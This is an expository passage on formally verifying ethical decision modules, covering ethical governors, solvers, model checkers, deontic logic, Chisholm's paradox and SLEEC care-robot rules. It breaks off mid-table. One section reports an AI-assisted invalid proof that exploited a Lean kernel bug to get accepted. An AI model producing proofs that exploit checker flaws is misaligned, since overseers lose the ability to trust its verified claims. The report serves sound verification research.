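# Formal verification of ethical decision modules, from consistent rules to hardware enforcement

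## What an ethical decision module is and what can be proved about it

An ethical decision module is the part of a machine that permits, forbids or ranks the machine's possible actions by explicit rules. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how computers might reason about right and wrong, have designed such modules for armed drones, pilotless aircraft, smart homes and therapy chatbots. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can apply formal verification to them. They state in logic what the module must do, then prove mathematically that a description of the module meets that statement. Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that such a machine does not choose its own standard of right and wrong, so the people who develop or deploy it are responsible for checking its reasoning.

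### The common design

Most designs split the work among separate components. A planner, which may be a neural network or an ordinary program, proposes actions that serve the machine's task. An abstraction layer turns sensor readings or text into the symbols used in the rules, such as "human on floor". The decision module uses only those symbols to block some of the proposed actions or rank them.

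*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes an ethical decision module that fits in a few dozen lines of C. Each ethical property has a priority and a test that returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if it does not. To compare two actions, the program adds up each action's violations at each priority level, starts at the highest level where the totals differ, and chooses the action with the lower total there. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. A truthful answer violates protection of life (priority 100) and a lie violates truthfulness (priority 50). The totals differ at 100, so the program chooses the lie but still records that it broke a rule. The priorities only express an order, so 100 does not mean twice as serious as 50. Designers can also mark a property as hard, which excludes any action that violates it as long as some other candidate violates no hard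 property. When two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the rules do not decide between them.

This program does not represent what truth or life is. It only reads flags set by the abstraction layer. If an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure on a user and the layer labels the conversation as harmless, the program will compute the wrong answer even though it applies its rules correctly.

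The design goes back to the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built at Georgia Tech in 2009 for armed military robots. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. It sat between the robot's controller and its weapons. Its inputs were the controller's proposed action, data from the robot's perception system, outside intelligence, and constraints drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It either allowed a lethal action, sometimes with a different weapon or release point, or blocked it and reported the constraint responsible to the robot's planning system.

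To pass the test, a proposed attack had to violate no prohibition and fulfil at least one obligation to use force, so being merely permissible was not enough. If the attack passed, the governor searched for the weapon and release position that would cause the least collateral damage, and it still suppressed the attack if the damage was too high for the military importance of the target. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside its permitted zone. The governor inferred that the target was close to a cultural landmark, which triggered the ban on attacking cultural property, and the drone held its fire. All of this depends on the robot correctly recognising the soldiers and the cemetery, and Arkin's team listed accurate target recognition as a major assumption. They demonstrated the prototype on simulated scenarios but offered no proof about it.

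*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line of work from this governor to GRACE, a recent architecture. In between are Alan Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates the outcome of each candidate action before filtering, and Louise Dennis's formal verification of such modules. GRACE applies rules both before and after planning. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the original AI picks a concrete action within those types, and a guard checks the choice. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a therapy assistant built on a language model. If a patient says they plan to hurt themselves and the permissible type is "report the risk", the assistant may propose to dial a number. The guard then has to establish that dialling this number would report the risk, which it would not if the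 number does not belong to an emergency service.

That step from a concrete act to a moral category is the hardest part of the design to make exact. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some applications the guard's check will be probabilistic at best. Robots have the same difficulty with sensor data. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that continuous sensor values can be turned into discrete propositions in many ways, and that a broad ethical term can enter a program only under one restricted reading.

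### Four separate claims

Take a care robot with two rules:

- If a person has been on the floor for 30 seconds or more, call for help.
- If the person has declined help, do not call.

Someone who describes this robot as "formally verified" could mean any of four things.

- The rules are mutually consistent: in every situation, some available action breaks none of them. This pair fails. A person who has been on the floor for 40 seconds and has declined help leaves the robot with no way to keep both rules.
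- The module obeys the rules. A program that stores the person's first answer and ignores later ones does not.
- The hardware implements the module. If a chip designer gives the timer only four bits, it counts to 15, returns to 0 and never reaches 30, however correct the program is.
- The rules are morally right. Someone with a head injury may decline help out of confusion, and no analysis of timers will settle whether the robot should go along with that.

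Formal tools can prove that the rules are consistent, that the module obeys them and that the hardware is correct, in each case relative to a mathematical model of what is being checked. The moral claim is of a different kind and is discussed near the end, after the steps from rules to circuits.

Software engineers have long drawn a related distinction. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats Barry Boehm's version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" Dennis and Fisher encountered the difference when they programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The house was dark and on fire, and people could leave only if the lights were on.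 The model assigned −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to the occupants' safety. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, so the house ruled out the evacuation. Its reasoning followed the principle exactly as the model expressed it. Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholders could easily have read and approved this model, and that sign-off therefore cannot replace verification.

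### Solvers, model checkers and proof assistants

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula that mixes logic with, for example, arithmetic, and returns either values that make the formula true or the answer "unsatisfiable". For the care robot, let *t* be the number of seconds the person has been on the floor, *d* "the person has declined" and *c* "the robot calls". Written without deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission, the rules are *t* ≥ 30 → *c* and *d* → ¬*c*, where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

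To find the conflict, the engineer checks whether both calling and not calling break a rule in some situation. Calling breaks a rule exactly when *d* holds, and not calling breaks a rule exactly when *t* ≥ 30. So the engineer submits "*d* and *t* ≥ 30", and the solver returns a counterexample such as *t* = 30 with *d* true. Checking only whether both formulas can be true together would miss the conflict, because they can be whenever nobody is on the floor.

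Suppose the designers add a defeater, or "unless" clause, to the first rule, so that it reads "call, unless the person has declined". The question becomes "*d*, and *t* ≥ 30, and not *d*", which is unsatisfiable. This result amounts to a proof. To prove that a claim always holds, one has the solver search for a case where it fails, and "unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists for any value of *t*.

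Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner explain the mechanism in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. Suppose the designers add a backup rule that calls at 60 seconds, and want to know whether a call can fall due before 30. The solver replaces "*t* ≥ 30" with a yes/no variable *p* and "*t* ≥ 60" with *q*, then searches for values that satisfy "not *p*, and (*p* or *q*)". It finds *p* false and *q* true. A second procedure, which handles the arithmetic, rejects this because no number is both below 30 and at least 60. The solver adds that fact as a new constraint ("*p* or not *q*"), searches again and finds no solution, so no call can fall due before 30 seconds. With *n* yes/no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the solver deduces what follows from each choice and abandons choices that lead to a contradiction early. In practice, yes/no solvers can check formulas with hundreds of thousands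 of variables.

These queries concern a single moment. To check whether a program keeps a rule over time, engineers use a model checker. Its inputs are a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a property in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the repaired rules the property could be G(*t* ≥ 30 ∧ ¬*d* → *c*), where G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and *d* now refers to the person's latest answer. The model checker searches all the states the machine can reach, then either confirms that the property holds or gives a sequence of events that breaks it. For the program that stores only the first answer, it would give this sequence: the person falls, declines help, asks for help after ten seconds, and at 30 seconds the robot does not call. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award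 for the method, report in *Model Checking* that some engineers use it only to find such sequences.

Model checking is limited by state explosion. If a system has *n* parts running side by side and each can be in *m* states, the whole system may have *m*ⁿ states, and a counter with *n* bits has 2ⁿ. A robot that tracks ten rooms with ten possible states each has ten billion combinations, while Emerson estimates that a checker that lists states one at a time can handle about a million. Kenneth McMillan found in 1987 that a compact formula can represent a huge set of states, which made it possible to check much larger systems. The other main remedy is to simplify the model. Since the care robot's rule depends only on whether 30 seconds have passed, one yes/no flag that may switch on at any step can replace the timer. The simplified model allows every behaviour of the original and some extra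 ones, so an "always" property proved for it also holds for the original. A counterexample may depend on one of the extra behaviours, so engineers have to replay it on the original program.

Proof assistants can cover cases that no search can exhaust. A user supplies definitions, a theorem and a proof, and the software accepts the proof or identifies the step that fails. For instance, a theorem could state that in a home with any number of residents, the module calls for each resident who is overdue and has not declined. The proof would show that this holds for an empty home, and that if it holds for any given number of residents, it also holds for one more. Writing such proofs takes more skill than running a model checker, and Luckcuck adds that the results are harder to explain to people without a mathematical background. A person, a search program or a language model may produce the proof,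 because a small core program (the kernel) rechecks every step. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to the core of the proof assistant Lean, explains that keeping the kernel small lets users have a large and convenient system without having to trust all of it.

### Proof compared with testing

A tester would stage some falls, lasting perhaps 10 seconds, 31 seconds and five minutes, with and without a refusal. The robot that remembers only the first answer would pass all of them, because the fault appears only when somebody changes their mind. Charisi and colleagues write that model checking compares the requirement with all possible executions of the system, while testing is less exhaustive.

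Tests can run on the actual machine, whereas a proof concerns a model. Luckcuck uses "reality gap" for the difference between models made at design time and the world the machine later operates in. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris whose engineers wrote 20 formal requirements and checked them by proof, in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Still, Luckcuck cites a comparison in which 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test also appeared in a low-fidelity simulation.

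### What a proof rests on

A verification tool is sound if everything it reports as proved follows from the definitions and axioms. Users normally take this for granted, but in July 2026 Lean was found to be unsound. According to the extracts from the maintainers' account that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic procedure. The disproof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, including that a given robot is safe. The maintainers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an independent checker did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the kernel's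 bug and a separate one in that checker. Few engineers would hit such a flaw by accident, but it matters more when the person or program writing the proof gains from having it accepted.

A sound tool can still prove the wrong thing. Lean's manual warns that its check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended informal meaning, which no kernel can test. The model of the program can also be wrong. De Moura and Bjørner describe a search routine that finds the midpoint of a list by adding two positions. The addition is harmless with unbounded whole numbers, but on a machine with 32-bit numbers, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ comes out as −2³¹, and the routine reads outside the list. Modelling the numbers as 32-bit values reveals the bug, which an analysis that treats them as unbounded will miss.

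The guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything assumed, without proof, to work correctly. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a data-compression program, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean. *who watches the watchers* reports two flaws found despite the proof: a memory overflow in the runtime software that compiled Lean programs depend on, and a weakness in lean-zip's archive parser that could let an attacker stall the program.

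Farrell and colleagues note that many specifications follow an assumption/guarantee pattern, which states at least some of these dependencies explicitly. For the care robot, the assumptions might be that the abstraction layer reports every fall and every answer correctly, that the clock keeps time, and that the processor executes the program as written. The guarantee would be that the module calls for help whenever a person has been on the floor for 30 seconds and has not declined. If the layer mistakes a person under a blanket for furniture, the robot does not call, but the theorem is still true because one of its assumptions was not met.

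## Writing ethical rules in a formal language

The formula *t* ≥ 30 → *c*, which stood for one of the care robot's rules, describes what the robot does, so it is false if somebody lies on the floor for a minute and the robot does not call. It does not express that the robot ought to have called, or what it ought to do now. Deontic logic adds an operator for "ought" so that a duty can hold even when it is not fulfilled. A group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers has taken a different approach with SLEEC, a language of stylised English sentences that software translates into logic.

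### Standard deontic logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the modern subject to work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. Its benchmark system, standard deontic logic, takes ordinary propositional logic and adds one operator, O, where O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if its negation is not. Two axioms do most of the work:

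- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O(*p*) → O(*q*)). If "*p* implies *q*" is obligatory and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory too.
- Axiom D: O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*). If *p* is obligatory, its opposite is not.

There is also a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory, which logicians accept mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple.

O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable relative to a given world if nobody in it violates the obligations that hold in the given world. O(*p*) is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one. The actual world need not be acceptable, so "the robot ought to call" can be true while the robot does nothing. Axiom D reflects the assumption that at least one acceptable world always exists. *p* and ¬*p* therefore cannot both be obligatory, because both would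 have to hold in that world.

This assumption rules out moral dilemmas. Suppose somebody, under pressure, promises one friend to meet Jones now and promises another friend not to. The natural formulas are O(*j*) and O(¬*j*), which contradict each other under axiom D. But people do make such promises, and their situation is awkward, not logically impossible. In other cases one duty plainly outweighs the other, as when a parent with a lunch appointment has to rush a choking child to hospital. Standard deontic logic can't express that difference in weight either, so engineers usually handle it with priority rankings.

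Deleting axiom D is not enough to allow conflicting duties, because with the rest of the system in place, a single dilemma still makes everything obligatory (*Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If both *j* and ¬*j* hold in every acceptable world, there are no acceptable worlds, so any statement is trivially true in all of them. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, instead changed the meaning of O by ranking worlds by value without assuming that any world is best. This produces a weaker logic that tolerates conflicting duties.

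Standard deontic logic has odd consequences even where no duties conflict. For example, if a robot ought to post a letter, the logic implies that it ought to post the letter or burn it, because posting it makes "post or burn" true. A planner given only the derived duty could fulfil it by burning the letter.

### Chisholm's paradox

The best-known problem concerns duties that apply because somebody has broken another duty. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and a machine needs them whenever it has missed a deadline or made a mistake. Roderick Chisholm published this example in 1963:

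1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four sentences can be true together, and none follows from the others. Here *g* stands for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(*g*) | sentence 1 |
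| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O(¬*t*) | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬*g* | sentence 4 |
| 5 | O(*g*) → O(*t*) | line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O(*t*) | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(¬*t*) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O(¬*t*) | line 6 and axiom D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, although the English sentences do not.

Writing the two conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction, but it can leave a rule without content. In line 2 the O covers the whole conditional, and in line 3 it covers only the second half. Suppose line 3, the sentence about staying at home, becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). In ordinary logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" is true in all of them, and the new formula follows from O(*g*) alone. "It ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns their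 house down" also follows from O(*g*).

The other repair is to rewrite the sentence about going as *g* → O(*t*). This sentence follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, and it would still follow with any other duty in place of O(*t*). Both repairs remove the contradiction only by making one of the four sentences a consequence of another.

Dropping axiom D does not solve the problem, because O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) both remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem, the "pragmatic oddity". In its example, a person promised to see a friend, will not do so, and therefore ought to apologise. Even without axiom D, the formulas imply that the person ought to keep the promise and also apologise for breaking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all deontic logicians agree that no combination of a one-place O and the ordinary "if … then" can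 express Chisholm's third sentence.

### Conditional obligation

Dyadic deontic logic treats "*q* is obligatory given *p*" as a single unit, O(*q*/*p*), instead of building it from O and →. On a common reading, O(*q*/*p*) is true if *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds. In the best worlds overall, Jones goes (*g*) and tells his neighbours he is coming (*t*). Among the worlds where he stays at home, the best are those where he does not tell them, since that would raise false hopes. If ⊤ is a condition that always holds, then O(*g*/⊤), O(*t*/*g*) and O(¬*t*/¬*g*) can all be true, because each concerns the best members of a different set of worlds.

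For this to work, the logic must reject what Parent's survey of dyadic deontic logic calls strengthening of the antecedent, the law that whatever is obligatory given *p* is also obligatory given *p* and *r*. Under that law, Jones's general duty to go would imply a duty to go given that he does not go.

A robot also needs unconditional conclusions about what it ought to do now. In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a dyadic logic that provides them. Its function *ob* assigns to each context (a set of worlds) the propositions that are obligatory there. A duty carries over to a narrower context only if it can still be met there. Once the Jones of the example has settled on staying at home, the duty to go does not carry over, because going is no longer possible. If he can still choose whether to tell his neighbours, the logic derives an actual obligation not to tell them. It also derives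 an ideal obligation to go and tell them, based on what was open to him before he decided, and he has violated this ideal obligation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here. The two obligations look like ordinary ones in force at different times. It also asks which of them should guide action, since Jones cannot satisfy both. An engineer could have the robot act on the actual obligation and log any failure to meet the ideal one as a violation, but that design choice does not follow from the logic.

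### Running deontic logic in a proof assistant

*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) shows how to automate a logic of conditional obligation without writing a new theorem prover. The paper defines the logic inside higher-order logic (HOL), which can make general statements about sets and functions as well as individual things. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL already works in HOL, so it can be used for proofs in the embedded logic.

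Their method treats a formula as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. "Jones goes" becomes the function that returns true for exactly those worlds in which he goes. Each logical operator then becomes a function that builds new formulas from old ones. In the notation below, λ*X* introduces a function with input *X*, ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is". For standard deontic logic, let *R w v* mean that world *v* is acceptable from world *w*. The definition of O is the possible-worlds meaning, typed out:

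O = λ*A*. λ*w*. ∀*v* (*R w v* → *A v*)

The conditional operator of Carmo and Jones is even shorter:

O = λ*A*. λ*B*. λ*X*. *ob A B*

This takes a condition *A*, a proposition *B* and a world *X*, and returns true if *ob* makes *B* obligatory in context *A*. The world *X* does not appear on the right, so a conditional obligation holds either in every world or in none. Actual obligation does depend on the world:

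Oₐ = λ*A*. λ*X*. *ob* (*av X*) *A* ∧ ∃*Y* (*av X Y* ∧ ¬(*A Y*))

Here *av X* is the set of worlds still open from *X*. The second half requires *A* to be false in at least one of them, so nothing already settled counts as an actual obligation.

An embedding is faithful if it is sound and complete, meaning that a formula is valid in the deontic logic exactly when the statement "this formula holds in every world" is valid in HOL. Soundness ensures that Isabelle cannot prove the translation of a formula that is invalid in the deontic logic, and completeness ensures that every valid formula has a valid translation. Benzmüller and colleagues proved both properties by mapping models of the deontic logic to models of HOL. Their proof does not establish whether Carmo and Jones chose good principles for reasoning about duty.

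That choice can matter a great deal, as Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, showed with an example based on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They gave Isabelle four statements:

- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
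- It has processed some data unlawfully.

This is Chisholm's pattern again. Under standard deontic logic, four automatic provers derived a contradiction, from which everything follows. They proved both that the company must erase the data and that it must not. As a test, the file also included an unrelated symbol for killing the boss, and the provers derived a duty to do that too. Benzmüller and Parent then changed only which logic the file imported. With Carmo and Jones's logic, Isabelle's tools found the rules consistent, proved the duty to erase, and rejected the duties to keep the data and to kill the boss. The example is very small, with three yes/no symbols standing in for a regulation, but it isolates the effect of the logic.

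Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, turned this way of working into a framework called LogiKEy. It has three layers:

- L1 contains the logics and combinations of logics.
- L2 contains ethical or legal theories written in one of those logics.
- L3 contains applications and test cases.

Each layer builds on the one below. After a bad result at L3, the designer can return to L2 to change a rule, or to L1 to change the logic. In the data protection example, the fault was in L1, so rewording the case at L3 would have been the wrong repair. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends each question to a range of automatic provers, while Nitpick looks for models and counterexamples.

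HOL is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question posed in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply to this common worry that simple deontic questions translate into decidable parts of HOL, and that undecidability often caused no problems in their case studies. Researchers have also used such embeddings for whole ethical theories, including Alan Gewirth's, as a later section describes.

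### SLEEC rules and the ALMI robot

Few lawyers or carers could check a definition written in lambda notation, but SLEEC ("social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural") rules look like English. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that these rules constrain how a system responds to conditions while it runs and do not set its overall goals.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the language with ALMI, a prototype care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. To arrive at its rules, stakeholders start from a principle such as respect for autonomy. They choose something observable to stand for it, here the user's assent, and tie that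 to a capability of the robot, here voice recognition. Three rules came out of this process:

- R1, the meal reminder: when MealTime then InformUser within 10 min, unless userOccupied then RemindLater.
- R2, the smoke alarm: when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 min.
- R3, the fallen person: when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 min, unless not humanAssents then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 min.

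Capitalised names are events, which happen at an instant, and lowercase names are measures, which the robot can read at any time. In R3, the defeater replaces a duty to call with a temporary ban on calling, which Calinescu and colleagues give as four minutes in the rule but three in their discussion. R2 and R3 can conflict, which the next section covers.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define exactly when a system obeys such rules. They describe its behaviour as a trace, which is a finite list of moments, each with a time, the events that occur then and the current value of every measure. "CallEmergencySupport within 4 min" is fulfilled if that event occurs at any point in the four minutes after the trigger, and the same phrase with "not" is fulfilled if it does not.

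Since one can write the same rule in many equivalent ways, Feng and colleagues first convert each rule to a normal form without defeaters. The conversion moves the exception into the trigger. R3 has one exception, so it becomes two plain rules:

- when HumanOnFloor and humanAssents then CallEmergencySupport within 4 min
- when HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 min

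SLEEC expresses contrary-to-duty obligations with the word "otherwise". For example, a designer could write "call support within 10 minutes, otherwise sound the alarm within 1 minute". The second duty starts only when the first deadline passes, so the two never conflict and no paradox arises. But under Feng and colleagues' definition, sounding the alarm fulfils the rule as a whole. A robot that never called support but always sounded the alarm on time would therefore comply fully, whereas under Carmo and Jones's logic it would still violate an ideal. "Otherwise" also cannot directly express Jones's situation, because he has to decide, before the time for going has passed, whether to tell his neighbours.

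### What "unless" means

People can read even a plainly worded rule in different ways. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Many people take it to mean both that Ana attends if she is not in Rome and that she stays away if she is. But a speaker can add "but if she is in Rome she may attend remotely" without contradiction, so the second claim is only suggested. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "unless" as "if not".

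The two readings of "unless" differ in what they allow a robot to do. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a dressing robot must start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. If "unless" means "if not", the rule requires nothing when the curtains are open, and the robot may dress the user in view of the street. The stronger reading forbids the robot from doing so. SLEEC uses the weaker reading, so a designer who wants a ban has to state it explicitly, as in R3.

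Chains of exceptions are harder still. Troquard and colleagues work with a nursing-home rule: open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case open them. They nest each exception inside the previous one, which gives three implications:

- request and dressed → open
- request, undressed and not highly distressed → refuse and explain
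- request, undressed and highly distressed → open

The way exceptions are bracketed affects the outcome if the last response is changed to "call a nurse" and a dressed but highly distressed user makes the request. With nested exceptions, distress counts only if the user is undressed, so the robot opens the curtains. Calinescu and colleagues instead give priority to the outermost exception that applies. If that means the last in the chain, the robot calls a nurse. Troquard and colleagues mention this alternative bracketing in a footnote. Both are reasonable, but a rule set checked under one and executed under the other could fail in the very cases the exceptions were written for.

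Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, would drop "unless". They argue that if it means "or", a rule with two exceptions has two translations that are not equivalent. In one, either exception excuses the robot, and in the other both must hold. They write the curtain rule as a sequence of tests: if the user is dressed, open; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open; else open. This fixes the order of the tests but leaves out the user's request, so a programmer has to add it back as a precondition.

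They also object to yes/no measures for words such as "dressed" and "distressed". In their scheme, the user chooses a score for each garment and counts as dressed once the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough, while one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) are not. A yes/no measure also needs a cut-off, but that cut-off is set inside the abstraction layer, where nobody reviewing the rules will find it.

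### Obligation and permission in the EU AI Act

The European AI Act, in force since August 2024, is harder to formalize than a curtain rule. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines which logics a formal version would need. The Act mostly states obligations with "shall" and prohibitions with "shall not", and it states permissions with "may" or "is empowered to". SLEEC's normal form has obligations and prohibitions but no operator for permission, so whatever the rules do not regulate is allowed by default.

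The Act also contains contrary-to-duty obligations. High-risk AI systems must comply with its requirements, and under Article 20 a provider who has reason to think that a system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty depends on the provider's belief, which may be mistaken. In other cases, one party's failure creates a duty for another. If a body that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the authority that appointed it must act. Other provisions depend on deadlines, exceptions or vague terms such as "strictly necessary". Lawniczak and Benzmüller match each feature with a suitable logic, but a single sentence of the Act often combines several of these features.

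Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded parts of the EU AI Act in Isabelle/HOL. Standard deontic logic was enough for the prohibited practices in Article 5, and Carmo and Jones's logic handled selected contrary-to-duty cases. Duties that bind particular parties were harder to handle. Lawniczak and Benzmüller embedded a logic of time, agency and obligation, but Nitpick could not find any model of it, presumably because all its models are infinite. They judged the logic unsuitable for checking the Act with existing tools.

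Even the simple cases required interpretation. The formalization of Article 20 fits Chisholm's pattern by stating that a provider whose system complies "must not" take corrective action, though according to a footnote, "need not" may be the better reading. A prover would accept either wording, and only someone who knows the law would notice that "must not" forbids a harmless act.

### Choosing a language

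| | Standard deontic logic | Carmo and Jones's logic | SLEEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties after a violation | Contradictory or empty | Yes, as ideal and actual obligations | Yes, as timed fallbacks |
| Permission | Yes | Yes | Only by default |
| Deadlines | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic tools | Provers and model finders | The same, through Isabelle/HOL | Solvers and model checkers |
| Intended readers | Logicians | Logicians | Lawyers, ethicists, engineers |

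SLEEC's narrower scope makes automation simpler, though not always fast. Troquard and colleagues translate untimed rules into propositional logic and prove that deciding whether a duty follows from them is coNP-complete. In the worst case, this is as hard as checking that a propositional formula is true under every assignment of values. Ordinary solvers can take on such questions, and the translation grows at most with the square of the rule's length. But the translation turns "ought to open" and "ought not to open" into two unrelated yes/no variables, so a solver can make both true without a contradiction. To detect such conflicts, a designer must add a constraint that excludes the combination, which restores axiom D.

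The evidence on readability is encouraging but indirect. Eight people, some without technical training, wrote the 233 SLEEC rules in Feng and colleagues' nine case studies. This shows that mixed teams can write in the language, but not that their members would all predict the same behaviour from a chain of exceptions. The tools' output is harder to read than the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that non-technical stakeholders struggle with the counterexamples from one SLEEC checker. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, a late emergency call appears as a string of event names, with the word "tock" marking each unit of time. To see what went wrong, a carer would have to count the tocks between HumanOnFloor and CallEmergencySupport.

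## Checking a rule set for conflicts, gaps and excessive restriction

A set of SLEEC rules can all be kept whenever no trigger occurs, so checking that they can all be kept is not enough, as with the care robot's two formulas. Feng and colleagues wrote two rules for a dressing robot that show the problem. One requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks. The other requires it to keep them closed for 40 minutes when any user asks, so the robot will break one of the rules the first time a dressed user asks.

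A useful check must require the trigger to occur, so Feng and colleagues extended SLEEC with statements called facts. A fact begins with "exists" and, unlike a "when" rule, is true only of histories that contain the event. The solver searches for a history that complies with both curtain rules and satisfies "exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed". No such history exists, which proves that a dressed user's request always forces the robot to break a rule.

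### Five faults in a rule set

In the definitions below, a permitted history is one in which the robot breaks no rule.

- **Vacuous conflict:** no permitted history contains the rule's trigger. The 30-minute curtain rule has this fault.
- **Situational conflict:** the rule works in some circumstances, but the robot can reach a situation, without having broken any rule, in which the trigger occurs and every possible continuation breaks one.
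- **Redundancy:** deleting the rule would permit nothing new. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks, and must open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. The 30-minute rule is then redundant. If the designer changes 20 minutes to 40, it no longer is.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules permit something that the stakeholders have listed as a concern. The 30-minute rule has an exception for undressed users, but it does not forbid the robot to open the curtains on one.
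- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules exclude something the robot is meant to do. Suppose it must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It will be gone after 25 minutes at the latest, so it cannot stay for the half hour that its designers intended.

Four of the five reduce to a search for a single history:

| Fault | The solver looks for a history that... | The fault is present if... |
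|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | keeps all the rules and triggers this one | none exists |
| Redundancy | keeps all the other rules and breaks this one | none exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | keeps all the rules and achieves the purpose | none exists |
| Insufficiency | keeps all the rules and realises the concern | one exists |

A solver cannot supply the concerns and purposes that the checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness need, so somebody has to write them down first. If nobody thought of a harm, the insufficiency check cannot reveal that the rules permit it.

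*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that designers also have to repair conflicts before they run these two checks. Suppose stakeholders worry that the robot might leave the room after a dressed user asks for the curtains. Under the contradictory pair of rules, no permitted history contains such a request, so none contains the worrying sequence, and the check reports that the rules prevent it.

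### The fallen person and the smoke alarm

Rules that look unrelated can have a situational conflict, as do two that Calinescu and colleagues give for the care robot ALMI. R2 requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires one within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but bans calls for four minutes if the person does not assent. The rules can conflict if the alarm sounds during that ban.

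If the person falls and refuses help at minute 0, R3 forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*, R2 requires a call between *s* and *s* + 2. That whole window lies inside the ban when *s* + 2 ≤ 4, so the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes.

| Alarm at minute | Window for the call | Time left by a four-minute ban | Time left by a one-minute ban |
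|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | none | after 1, up to 2 |
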